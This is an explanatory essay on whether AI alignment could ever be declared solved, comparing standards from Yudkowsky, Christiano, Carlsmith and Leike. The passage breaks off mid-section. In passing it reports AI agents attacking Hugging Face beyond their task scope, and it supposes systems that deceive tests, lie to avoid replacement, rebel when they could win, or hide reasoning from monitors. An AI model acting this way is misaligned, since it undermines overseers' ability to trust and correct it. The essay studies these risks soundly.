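# Can AI alignment ever be declared solved?

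## The dispute and the argument in outline

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably do what its designers or users intend, and above all not seek power they did not intend it to have. This is a research problem because nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour by hand. An automated training process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and the developers then have to find out how it behaves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers can neither confidently explain why such a system made a given choice nor predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations.

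The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. No such system exists, though several leading companies aim to build one. A misaligned superintelligence could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems acting against human intent become the dominant actors and humans cannot reverse this. Official definitions are slightly broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes any scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is.

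By early 2026 some researchers thought that most of the work on alignment was done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was also more optimistic than ever, yet he called his own essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He wrote that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what today's models produce, an advantage they will lose with superhuman systems.

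Later that year AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes from an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which classed the episode as a misalignment incident. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task and that other agents were taking part, then carried on. Großmann concludes that AI safety is not the kind of problem that anyone solves once and for all, which is a broader claim than one incident could support.

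### What a declaration would change

A company with a new, more capable model has to decide whether to release it. The 2023 essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* predicted that the evidence would be ambiguous when developers faced this decision about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that is at least as capable as humans in every domain). They would have to gamble on deployment or hold back a system that they ought to release. A companion essay, *Want to win the AGI race?*, doubted that people would accept "probably not" as the answer to whether a superhuman AI would go haywire.

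The companies face the same judgement earlier. Leike wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it. He does not expect humans to align superintelligence directly. Relying on such a model would be a handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems take over research or other decisions without checking each step. Somebody would have to judge that the model was aligned well enough to work on the rest of the problem, though nobody would need to announce that alignment in general was solved.

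Under campaigners' proposals, declaring alignment solved would end a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that helped found the field, wants all AI development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty to that effect. It would prohibit training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a scale that some existing models exceed, and they think the halt might last for decades. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", together with strong public support. This condition could be met years before or after MIRI's, because it depends on scientific and public opinion rather than on whether the problem has been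 solved.

The answer also affects funding and careers. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* estimates that there were about 1,250 AI safety researchers worldwide in 2025, while the frontier companies together employed more than 17,000 people. The comparison is rough because the second figure includes all staff. If alignment is nearly finished, some of those 1,250 should do something else, as Garriga-Alonso did. If it is solvable but unsolved, there are probably too few of them. Großmann, who thinks a solution may never come, would put resources into making institutions more resilient to AI.

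### Fact, knowledge and announcement

People who argue about whether alignment "is solved" can have any of three claims in mind. Each can hold where another fails.

One is a claim about the AI systems themselves, true or false whatever anyone believes. Suppose that a company trains a superintelligence with today's methods, and by luck the system acquires exactly the motives its makers wanted. That system is aligned, but quite possibly nobody can tell, because a misaligned system that expected to be watched could give the same reassuring answers in every test. (Most people mean more than one lucky system by a solution, and definitions of "solved" differ on how much more they require.) Waiting to see what happens does not settle the matter either, because, as Großmann points out, an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none.

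Another claim is that someone knows a system is aligned. A team might find a way to read a model's goals from its weights, test the method on hundreds of models in which colleagues have planted secret goals, and find those goals every time. If the team then correctly concludes that its company's newest system has no secret goals, it is fair to say the team knows the system is aligned. Almost nobody else would know this if the company kept the method and the weights secret.

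Anyone who announces that alignment is solved is asking other people to rely on that claim. Suppose the same company now tells governments that the problem is solved and asks them to lift a ban. The team's private knowledge gives the governments little reason to agree, since a company with a faulty method and a product to sell would make the same announcement. The governments would want outsiders to check the claim, but such checks seem to be rare at present. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and was coded by one person, and Navaie's confidence interval allows for up to 27.8% of papers citing such a check. Even at that rate, most published claims in the field would lack one.

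Someone can also be justified in making an announcement that turns out to be false. An independent panel might apply the best available tests, find nothing wrong and say so, and a later disaster would not show that it had been careless. Großmann notes that negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time, and he wants alignment judged in the same way, against a target fixed in advance. If the same principle applies to announcements, a century of safety would not show that a reckless company had been justified in making one.

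An outcome standard states what must be true of AI systems for alignment to count as solved. An evidence standard states what must be shown, and with how much certainty, before anyone may say that the outcome standard is met. Together they form a completion criterion if they are precise enough that one could tell whether they are met. MIRI's sentence contains a loosely worded outcome standard but no evidence standard. The Future of Life Institute's statement comes closer to an evidence standard, though it leaves open how scientists would reach their consensus.

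Whether alignment is *solvable* is a separate question. Leike thinks it increasingly looks solvable but insists that this does not make it solved. The researcher Paul Christiano, whom the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), argued that the failure to solve alignment so far is only weak evidence that nobody can. In his experience, clean algorithmic problems are usually solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible. One could consistently believe that alignment can and will be solved, but that nobody will ever be in a position to say that it has been.

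### The argument

The sceptical argument concludes something close to that last possibility. No single author sets out the full argument, so the reconstruction below draws on several, some of whom would reject parts of it.

1. Announcing that alignment is solved requires justified belief that AI systems, including stronger ones still to come, will not cause a catastrophe.
2. No proof, test or track record can justify that belief.
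3. So nobody is ever justified in announcing that alignment is solved.

Critics of the people who warn about AI then add a further step:

4. Advocates who demand such an announcement are asking for the impossible, and nothing could count as evidence against their warnings.

Premise 1 covers stronger systems because an announcement confined to today's models would not help anyone decide whether to build superintelligence. It refers to catastrophe because some mistakes would be final. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide the future into the periods before and after AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second. The first use of an AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe is sometimes called the first critical try, because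 nobody can correct a mistake made then. If the transition is gradual, with many recoverable failures along the way, premise 1 requires much less foresight.

Much also depends on what "justified" means. The Nautilus opinion article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* rejects "only probabilistic confidence" on questions of control and alignment, and puts the burden of proof on the companies. Read literally, this demands certainty. Navaie also sets a severe standard, but his requires more stringent evidence as the possible failure becomes worse and harder to reverse. He warns that even a 0.1% risk of failure could hide an existential catastrophe. He cites commercial aviation's target, a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour, only as an analogy. Alignment has no accident statistics, settled list of failure modes or stable operating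 conditions from which to calculate such a figure.

Premise 2 has to rule out three routes to justified belief. One is proof, and the case against it rests on mathematical results about the difficulty of verifying complex systems. Some papers draw very strong conclusions from these results. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), for example, claims that a "safety-critical AI system" is a logical impossibility. Großmann, who surveys such results, is more careful. He writes that they concern the worst case and do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

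Testing runs into what Navaie calls an evidence-of-absence problem. A single working program shows that a model can write one, but no finite set of tests can show that a model will never do something terrible, because the range of possible inputs is effectively unlimited. The model may also behave well because it is being tested, so a clean result could be a product of deception. Track records come from weaker systems, whereas Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure.

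These serious difficulties show that certainty is out of reach, but it is much less clear that they rule out justified belief. Navaie himself sees value in incomplete evidence. He compares AI safety to medicine, where trials make claims about treatments more reliable even though they never cover every patient. The argument works only if "justified" means the same thing in both premises. If it means "certain", premise 2 is easy to defend, but premise 1 sets a standard that no aircraft or medicine has ever met. If it means "supported strongly enough, given the stakes", premise 1 is reasonable, but premise 2 needs a separate argument about how strong the evidence could become. That argument would also have to address proofs, tests and track records in combination. Safety engineers already combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system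 is acceptably safe in a particular use.

Step 3, even if it is sound, leaves the facts alone. The lucky superintelligence would still be aligned.

Step 4 contains two accusations: that the standard for lifting a ban is impossible to meet, and that events could not refute the predictions being made. Either could be true without the other. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the second accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory they call "functionally unfalsifiable" if it yields no testable predictions about systems that exist before superintelligence. They also doubt that people should wait for alignment to be "solved". They argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them, without anyone discovering a solution. The first accusation fits the Nautilus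 article better than it fits the Future of Life Institute, since scientists have reached broad consensus on many questions without proof.

### Opposite uses of the conclusion

People who agree on step 3 disagree about what to do. Yampolskiy, who works at the University of Louisville, holds that safe general superintelligence is mathematically impossible. In a 2026 interview, The Great Simplification's *Don’t Build Gods*, he argues for a permanent ban instead of a pause, with development limited to tools built for specific tasks. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece with a similar outlook, criticizes safety researchers themselves. Christiano thought that if people learned the problem was impossible, they would be more likely to coordinate on not building dangerous systems, because nobody wants an unaligned AI.

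Großmann is similarly pessimistic and fears that waiting for a solution will delay measures needed now. He wants continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society and repeated decisions about which uses to restrict. The essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to parenting or marriage, which people maintain but never complete. Barnett and colleagues would keep building AI and fix problems as they appear.

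None of these policies follows from step 3 alone. Supporters of a permanent ban must also hold that nobody should build what nobody can show to be safe. The opposite view needs the added premise that a test no technology could pass is no reason to hold this one back. The conclusion is most awkward for those who want a halt *until* alignment is solved. If nobody can ever justifiably say that it has been solved, a temporary halt has no legitimate end, and MIRI's position becomes hard to tell apart from Yampolskiy's.

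## What would count as solving alignment

According to premise 1 of the sceptical argument, declaring alignment solved requires justified belief that AI systems, including stronger future ones, will not cause a catastrophe. Whether that much is needed depends on the standard for a successful outcome. Standards range from an AI that will probably not kill a billion people to one that shares every value humans would hold after unlimited reflection.

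Researchers do not agree on what "alignment" means. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), some of the definitions in use are incompatible. A common one concerns an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists still do not know whether today's systems have coherent goals, so in practice much research aims only to make AI behave as intended. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers often disagree about which feature of an AI they are trying to align. On one conception, an AI is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks users give it, so aligning it means making it better at those tasks. Someone using this definition could call alignment solved once AI systems did their tasks reliably, while still knowing little about whether a very capable system would seek power.

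Leike separates capability from alignment in *What is the alignment problem?*, an early essay on his blog. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. In his example, a customer service representative does not answer a question, either because they don't know the answer (a capability problem) or because they have orders not to reveal it (an alignment problem), and the customer usually cannot tell which. Leike's "hard problem" is aligning AI on tasks that humans find difficult to evaluate, and any standard that covers superintelligence has to deal with such tasks.

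### The minimal bar

Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, sets a standard for solving alignment in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that is much lower than certainty. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50% chance of killing more than one billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He says he is not asking for provable alignment, a superintelligence with exactly human values, or absolute certainty that an AI will not kill everyone.

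He sets the bar so low because he thinks almost all of the difficulty is in reaching it. He puts the probability that an AGI built with existing techniques would kill everyone at roughly 1. He thinks developers who could get the risk well below that could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. He does not regard this as impossible in principle. He guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but without one they have to succeed on the first critical try.

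Soares endorses the same threshold. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), he counts an AGI as safe if its deployment has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He notes that this definition doesn't mention certainty or proof. He doubts that anyone will be able to prove much about the relevant systems, and he calls it a misconception that proofs were a key part of MIRI's strategy. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that they are demanding proof of safety. They approve of society taking justified risks. They write that if AI were a car, their objection would be that it is heading for a cliff, not that its seatbelts are faulty.

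Soares uses a comparison from computing to support the claim that the last stretch is easy. If a circuit that works partly by chance gives the right answer 51% of the time, engineers can usually make it much more reliable. For example, they can run it many times and take the majority answer, which works because errors in separate runs are independent. The comparison may not hold for AGI, because nobody could rerun an AGI that had killed a billion people, and systems built by the same method would probably share the same flaw. The claim may still be true, but it rests on a judgement about how engineering problems tend to go.

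The word "pivotal" matters as much in this standard as the number. A pivotal task is one that prevents anybody else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. Building a weak, harmless AI would not meet the standard, because it would do nothing to stop those five. His usual example of a pivotal task is burning all the GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He does not advocate this, but uses it as a slightly exaggerated measure of how powerful the AI would have to be.

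A system that powerful could also kill everyone, so making it more useful also makes it harder to keep safe. Yudkowsky claims that no pivotal task is weak enough to be safe by default. Some people reject the plan altogether. One reader replied to Soares that a single world-saving system is the wrong goal, and that safety is an ongoing process with many layers, such as monitoring and careful deployment.

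A pivotal task is also needed only if there is a race to build AGI. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity could not simply decide against building AGI, because the chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. If the treaty MIRI now proposes stopped the race, nobody would need an AI to disable the competition, and a safe AI that was merely very useful might be good enough.

The minimal bar is partly about how confident someone can be beforehand. An AI will either kill a billion people or not, and the 50% describes that confidence. Yudkowsky makes this explicit when he asks for "justifiable cause to believe" that a pivotally useful AGI will not kill literally everyone. He does not say how to estimate the chance, so two experts could study the same system and disagree about whether it passes.

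### An AI that is trying to help

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano defines alignment by motive, calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. His example is a human assistant trying their hardest to help. If developers build an AI that relates to its operator in the same way, he would say they have solved the alignment problem.

An AI that is aligned in Christiano's sense can still make mistakes. It may buy apples for someone who prefers oranges because it wrongly believes that the person likes apples, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Such mistakes could cause a catastrophe, so a company could truthfully announce that it had solved alignment in this sense without believing what premise 1 requires, and governments would have good reason to ask for more.

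Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". Nobody knows exactly what it means for an AI system to try to do something. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution shaped humans for reproductive success, but most people do not spend their lives trying to have as many children as possible. What the operator "wants" is even harder to define, and he regards clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

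### Safe access to superintelligence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), asks for considerably more than good intentions. He says that people have solved the problem if they achieve four things:

- Safety: they avoid a loss of control.
- Benefits: they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- Creation: they build superintelligent AI agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans of their own.
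- Elicitation: they become able to safely draw out the main beneficial capabilities of those agents, so that the agents perform about as well as they would if they were trying their best.

Each condition is narrower than it sounds. The safety condition excludes only disasters in which AI systems "go rogue", meaning they seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended. If people voluntarily hand their institutions over to AI and regret it, the result may be terrible, but it does not count as a loss of control. The benefits condition requires only access, so it still holds if a superintelligence could cure cancer but its owners never ask it to. The creation condition requires only a minimal superintelligence, not the most powerful AI anyone could ever build.

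Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from two other ways of not failing. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, which is the situation today. They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay in control, but cannot safely use most of what the agents can do. For example, they might confine a superintelligence to mathematical research. People who avoid the problem might still get many of the benefits, more slowly, from narrower AI or AI only somewhat better than humans. Yampolskiy's permanent ban is a form of avoidance. Carlsmith thinks people should accept major sacrifices to avoid the problem if the alternative is losing control.

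More controversially, Carlsmith's definition doesn't require the AI to have any particular motives. Developers can count as having solved alignment even if they get safe and useful work from a superintelligence partly by restricting what it can do. In an extreme case, the AI would behave well only because it was closely guarded, and would kill its makers at the first good opportunity. Many people would hesitate to call that a solution to *alignment*. Carlsmith acknowledges that he is deliberately departing from some standard usage.

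He sets the standard where he does because of what he wants from a solution. He cares most about what he calls transition benefits: superintelligent help in making the next generation of AI safe, dealing with reckless developers, and deciding what to do next. With that help, people would not need to have worked out everything else beforehand.

### The stricter standards

Carlsmith considers several stricter standards and adopts none of them. One, *safety at all scales*, requires that people be able to scale up safely to the most powerful AI agents possible. He thinks humans would be mistaken to try to foresee all the problems such systems would raise, because a minimal superintelligence would be far better at this and could tell people if it found no safe way to continue. If it tried its hardest and still found no safe way, humans would not have done better.

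*Fully competitive safety* also requires a low "alignment tax", the researchers' term for the extra time and money that safety takes. The tax must be so low that careful developers can keep up with extremely reckless ones all the way to the most powerful AI possible. Carlsmith replies that the tax only has to be low enough to prevent a loss of control in the competition that actually exists. Reckless developers do not want to lose control of their AI either, so others may be able to persuade them to be more careful or share safety techniques with them.

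*Permanent safety* means the world is secure against loss of control forever, either because people know how to keep scaling safely or because nobody is scaling any more. Carlsmith grants that this is close to what "solved" suggests in ordinary English, since it sounds odd to say someone solved a problem and later failed at it. He declines to use this standard because he thinks seeking such finality means trying to control the future too tightly.

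He does not even require *near-term safety*, his term for avoiding any loss of control in the first few decades after superintelligence arrives. He treats stabilising the world as something people might do with an aligned superintelligence, rather than as part of aligning it. He also finds some ways of stabilising the world frightening, especially those involving a lot of top-down control.

The most demanding standard on his list is *complete alignment*. An AI is completely aligned if it fully shares the values people would settle on after as much reflection as they needed. The classic argument for needing such an AI begins with the assumption that nobody can contain a superintelligence. Guards and locked rooms will not hold it, it will find ways around internal rules such as "don't lie", and it will resist anyone who tries to correct it or shut it down. Its long-term goals will therefore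 determine the whole future. According to an idea known as value fragility, even slightly wrong goals will produce a future with almost nothing of value.

Carlsmith does not take any of these steps for granted. He thinks that internal rules and limits on what an AI can do both probably have a role, and that people should not give up on being able to correct or switch off a superintelligence. He finds the extreme version of value fragility quite counterintuitive, because it implies that a future guided by anything other than one's own exact present values is doomed. He is unsure what a more moderate version should be. Even Yudkowsky, who takes value fragility very seriously, does not include exact human values in his minimal bar.

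In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values, according to Transformer. Developers have since trained models on vast quantities of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso now thinks that such models understand human values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, goes further and says that models inherit many humanlike motivations from this training. If so, giving an AI roughly the right values may be much easier than researchers once expected. That would make most of the standards above easier to meet, but it would not settle the argument about complete alignment, which is over whether roughly right is good enough. A system can also understand human values very well without acting on them.

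Carlsmith's standard doesn't require complete alignment, but it still isn't easy to meet. He wants superintelligent AI to help design the next generation of AI, so some of the systems people build must be willing to keep their successors safe and useful, given the options those systems actually have.

### A formal definition

If "aligned" had an exact mathematical meaning, people could in principle check whether a system was aligned. Leike's *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022) describes a "once-and-for-all" solution built on such a definition. It would have four parts: a formal theory of what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person, a fair process for finding out what people value, training methods that produce fully aligned systems, and tools for proving that a given system is fully aligned. The solution would work for AI of any capability, so the only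 remaining task would be to make sure everyone used it.

Leike wanted the theory to be precise enough for a computer to check statements about particular systems, and he wanted researchers to generally agree with its definition. The theory would have to cover contradictory preferences and tasks that the person giving the orders cannot understand, and settle or avoid the question of which part of a complex system is the agent. "We don't have anything like this right now," he wrote, and he was not sure how to approach it. The closest existing work failed most of his requirements. He admitted that researchers did not know what it means for a system to be fully aligned.

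Leike wanted the process for finding out what people value to give every human equal power over the result, to operate outside any technology company, and to let values change over time. He suspected that no process could satisfy all of his conditions perfectly. But he noted that voting remains meaningful even though mathematicians have proved that no voting system can have every desirable property.

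He also described an alternative, in which alignment research stays ahead of AI capabilities and makes each new generation safe enough. He expected researchers to follow this gradual path until they discovered a permanent solution, but he did not know whether either was possible. By January 2026, progress on the gradual path had made him more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he explains that developers can adjust their safeguards step by step as models improve.

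Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a formal framework called Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard term in learning theory for a system that will very likely make few errors. They replace one overall objective with a collection of specific requirements, and ask whether a system that satisfies the requirements used in training will also satisfy others it has not encountered. They show how much independent evaluation is needed for rigorous evidence of alignment across the whole collection. This gives part of the problem a precise meaning, but it is not the theory Leike hoped for. Somebody still has to choose requirements that faithfully capture what people want, and they say that their framework "does not solve alignment in full".

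Yampolskiy and his co-author argue in a Nautilus article that controlling a superintelligence would require people to be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify those explanations and predictions. They think nobody could consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even knowing its ultimate goals, and conclude that the control problem has no solution. Their requirement seems too strong. A beginner playing a chess program cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but can be very confident that it will follow the rules and win. Similarly, people who could not predict a superintelligence's specific actions might still be confident that it would not seize power.

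### The standards compared

The table runs roughly from weaker to stronger. "Safe elicitation" stands for Carlsmith's four-part definition and "intent alignment" for Christiano's. The last column matters because, as Großmann points out, anyone who judges alignment by its consequences has to specify the period, which people often leave unclear.

| Standard | What must be true | Of which systems | For how long |
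|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal bar | Less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people during a pivotal task | One AGI powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous one | Until it completes the task |
| Intent alignment | The AI is trying to do what its operator wants | Each powerful AI, judged separately | No period stated |
| Safe elicitation | Nobody has lost control, and some people can safely obtain the main benefits | At least one set of minimally superintelligent agents | Up to the moment of success |
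| Near-term safety | No loss of control occurs | All AI systems in the world | Roughly the first few decades of superintelligence |
| Safety at all scales | People are in a position to keep scaling safely | Every level up to the most powerful AI possible | Until AI reaches its technological limit |
| Fully competitive safety | Safe scaling costs almost nothing extra | Every level up to the most powerful AI possible, despite reckless rivals | Until AI reaches its technological limit |
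| Permanent safety | The world is secure against loss of control | All AI systems in the world | Forever |
| Complete alignment | The AI fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection | The superintelligences that people build | Indefinitely, even if nobody can correct them |
| Once-and-for-all solution | A proof shows that the system is fully aligned with fairly chosen values | All future AI systems | Indefinitely |
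| Human control | People can explain, predict and verify the AI's choices | Any superintelligence | As long as it operates |

The standards cannot be ranked so that meeting one means meeting all those below it. One developer could build a completely aligned AI while another built one that killed everybody. A world that banned superintelligence could be permanently safe without ever having aligned an AI.

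### Four hard cases

*One company succeeds while another company's AI escapes.* Suppose that one company has a safe and helpful superintelligence, but a rival's AI has already copied itself across the internet and nobody can stop it. The first company has achieved intent alignment. It has also met Carlsmith's standard, as long as the rogue AI has not yet taken over. Carlsmith accepts this, and says that a solution in his sense is "very much not enough" to prevent a loss of control, even in the near term. The company has not met the minimal bar if its AI cannot stop the rival's, because its AI is then not pivotal. Near-term safety and permanent safety also fail if the rogue AI eventually wins. A government that ended a worldwide ban because one company had succeeded would therefore be relying on the safety of that company's AI to protect it from everyone else's.

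An AI that perfectly obeys a dictator might invade a neighbouring country on the dictator's orders. Carlsmith says that an AI general who does this has not necessarily gone rogue, though it would if it ignored the dictator's instructions or refused to hand back control of the army. Christiano's definition also counts the AI as aligned, because it is trying to do what its operator wants. It meets Yudkowsky's bar too if it is pivotal and unlikely to kill a billion people. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. The dictator's AI is aligned with the dictator and with hardly anyone else. Only Leike's once-and-for-all solution clearly excludes it, because his process for choosing values must not favor any individual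 over the rest of humanity. Complete alignment might exclude it, depending on whose reflection counts. Most announcements that alignment is solved would therefore leave open whether the people in charge of the AI can be trusted.

*A safe superintelligence reports that it cannot safely build its successor.* Carlsmith counts this as a solution because people have the help they wanted, even though it is bad news. His reason for not requiring safety at all scales already covers this case. Safety at all scales and fully competitive safety both fail, but permanent safety could still hold if everyone believed the report and stopped there. The AI might be mistaken, or it might be lying because it does not want to be replaced. Carlsmith's definition rules out the lie by assuming that people can already get the AI's honest best effort, but anyone who received such a report would have to check that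 assumption.

*An AI is safe now but would rebel in remote circumstances.* The same is probably true of most trustworthy people, who might betray an employer in some situation they will never face. Carlsmith judges an AI by how it behaves given the options it actually has, so this AI can pass. It can also meet the minimal bar if the dangerous circumstances are unlikely enough. It would fail complete alignment if the rebellion came from values that people would reject on reflection. It would probably fail Leike's verification too, because he wants the proof to cover every edge case. Christiano's definition gives no clear answer, since it is hard to say whether an AI with this hidden disposition is "trying" to help.

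This last case matters little if the AI would rebel only after a bizarre sequence of inputs that nobody will ever type. It matters more if the AI would rebel only when it had an opportunity to win, because those circumstances become less remote each time people give it more responsibility. Carlsmith notes that rogue behaviour becomes more effective when AI systems already run a company's security or a country's police. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers have to train an AI in conditions where it cannot do serious harm, and then rely on its good behaviour in conditions where it can.

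### Which standards support premise 1

Some of the standards are impossible to meet, or at least far from being met. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, people will never have the kind of control he describes. LaCroix's definition, read literally, also makes full alignment impossible for a superintelligence. He writes that misalignment emerges whenever an AI's objectives are badly specified or the AI and the humans it serves have different information. A superintelligence will always know things that its users do not, so by this definition it could never be fully aligned.

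Permanent safety, by contrast, could be achieved, but declaring it would require good grounds for a claim about every AI that anyone will ever build. A system could also be completely aligned, but nobody could check this directly, because nobody has access to the values that people would hold after unlimited reflection. Nobody has shown that safety at all scales or Leike's once-and-for-all solution is impossible, but researchers currently have no clear way to establish that either has been achieved.

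These standards fit premise 1 as it stands, including its clause about stronger systems still to come. The minimal bar, intent alignment and safe elicitation don't require that clause, because each describes something that particular AI systems could achieve by a particular date, whatever happens with later systems. Anyone announcing a solution in one of these three senses would need good evidence about those systems, which may be very hard to get, but wouldn't need to know anything about every AI that will ever exist. Critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, of demanding the impossible, but their published bar is among the weakest in the table.

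Some of the weaker standards are more useful than others for deciding whether to build superintelligence. Carlsmith's definition requires that somebody has already built it. If a treaty banned superintelligence until people had solved alignment in his sense, they could meet its condition only by breaking it. Yudkowsky's bar avoids this problem because it concerns what people can justifiably expect of a system before they use it. A version of premise 1 suited to this decision would require developers to have justified belief, at a stated level of risk, about the system they are about to switch on, and to make a fresh judgement for its successor.

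## Whether alignment is a task that can end

If developers have to judge each new system afresh, they may never be able to stop. Some writers conclude that alignment is a kind of upkeep, so "solved" is the wrong word for it. In their view, nobody can declare alignment solved, however good the evidence becomes, because it has no finished state.

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that alignment will likely be "an ongoing, never-ending process of negotiation, adaptation, and correction". It mocks the hope that a clever team will solve the problem with a paper called "Alignment is All You Need". The essay compares alignment to raising children, which no parent ever "solves". A well-behaved twelve-year-old may be hiding their browsing history, and a child who dutifully attends synagogue may become an atheist in college. Similarly, husbands and wives change over twenty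 years and have to renegotiate, governments make and break alliances, and no central bank has made an economy immune to recessions.

### Why the work might never end

One premise of this view is that there is no single party to align an AI to. If developers align it to individual users, it will help malicious ones. Ordinary users can also push it in a bad direction. Positive user feedback made one GPT-4o update excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it. The alternatives also have problems, since shareholders want profit, majorities can oppress minorities, and AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group. An objectively correct morality might avoid these conflicts, but according to the essay, it is doubtful that anyone can find one. If people relied on an AGI to find it, they could not check the answer without already trusting the AGI.

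Values and systems also change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that even if people broadly agreed today on which uses of AI are acceptable, they would have to keep re-examining the question as models gained new capabilities and laws and attitudes shifted. It suggests regularly asking the people affected, for example by voting, and updating models to match. Refusing to update models could also cause harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant aligned to their past preferences. One of the main risks it identifies is value lock-in, where the assistants hold people to old views and society stops developing new ones. The study used simulated people, and real people's views may be harder to hold in place.

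AI systems may change the values that people use to judge them, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, people who deal with AI all the time may gradually become more willing to let it act on its own. The AI would then seem better aligned, even though only the people judging it had changed.

The last premise is that each fix alters the problem. Großmann cites evidence that developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but that penalising the model in training for what they find can encourage it to conceal what it is doing. Having AI agents work together can also create new problems. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the way agents organise themselves may cause some or all of them to diverge from what their users want, and that alignment must therefore be a "dynamic and social process". Großmann describes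 an experiment in which teams of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that nobody had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned to begin with.

The upkeep view has become common in academic work. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". One person did the coding, covering only the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of about half the papers, and the search stopped at November 2023. The definition is a reasonable summary of the way many computer scientists discuss values, but it can't show that alignment has no end, because a definition only records how people have decided to use a word.

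*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the more practical argument that people who believed they had achieved perfect alignment would stop watching, and dangerous drift would begin. This would be a reason not to announce a solution even if the announcement were true. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that alignment is "not one and done" and requires continual updates, but constant adjustment has risks too. The paper also says that a model's values need some stability, because people who want to misuse the model will try to change them.

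### Wicked problems

The essay supports its argument with a theory from urban planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones, meaning tricky rather than evil. A chess problem is tame, whereas deciding where to build a motorway or how to reduce street crime is wicked. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, two of which bear directly on whether anyone could declare alignment solved.

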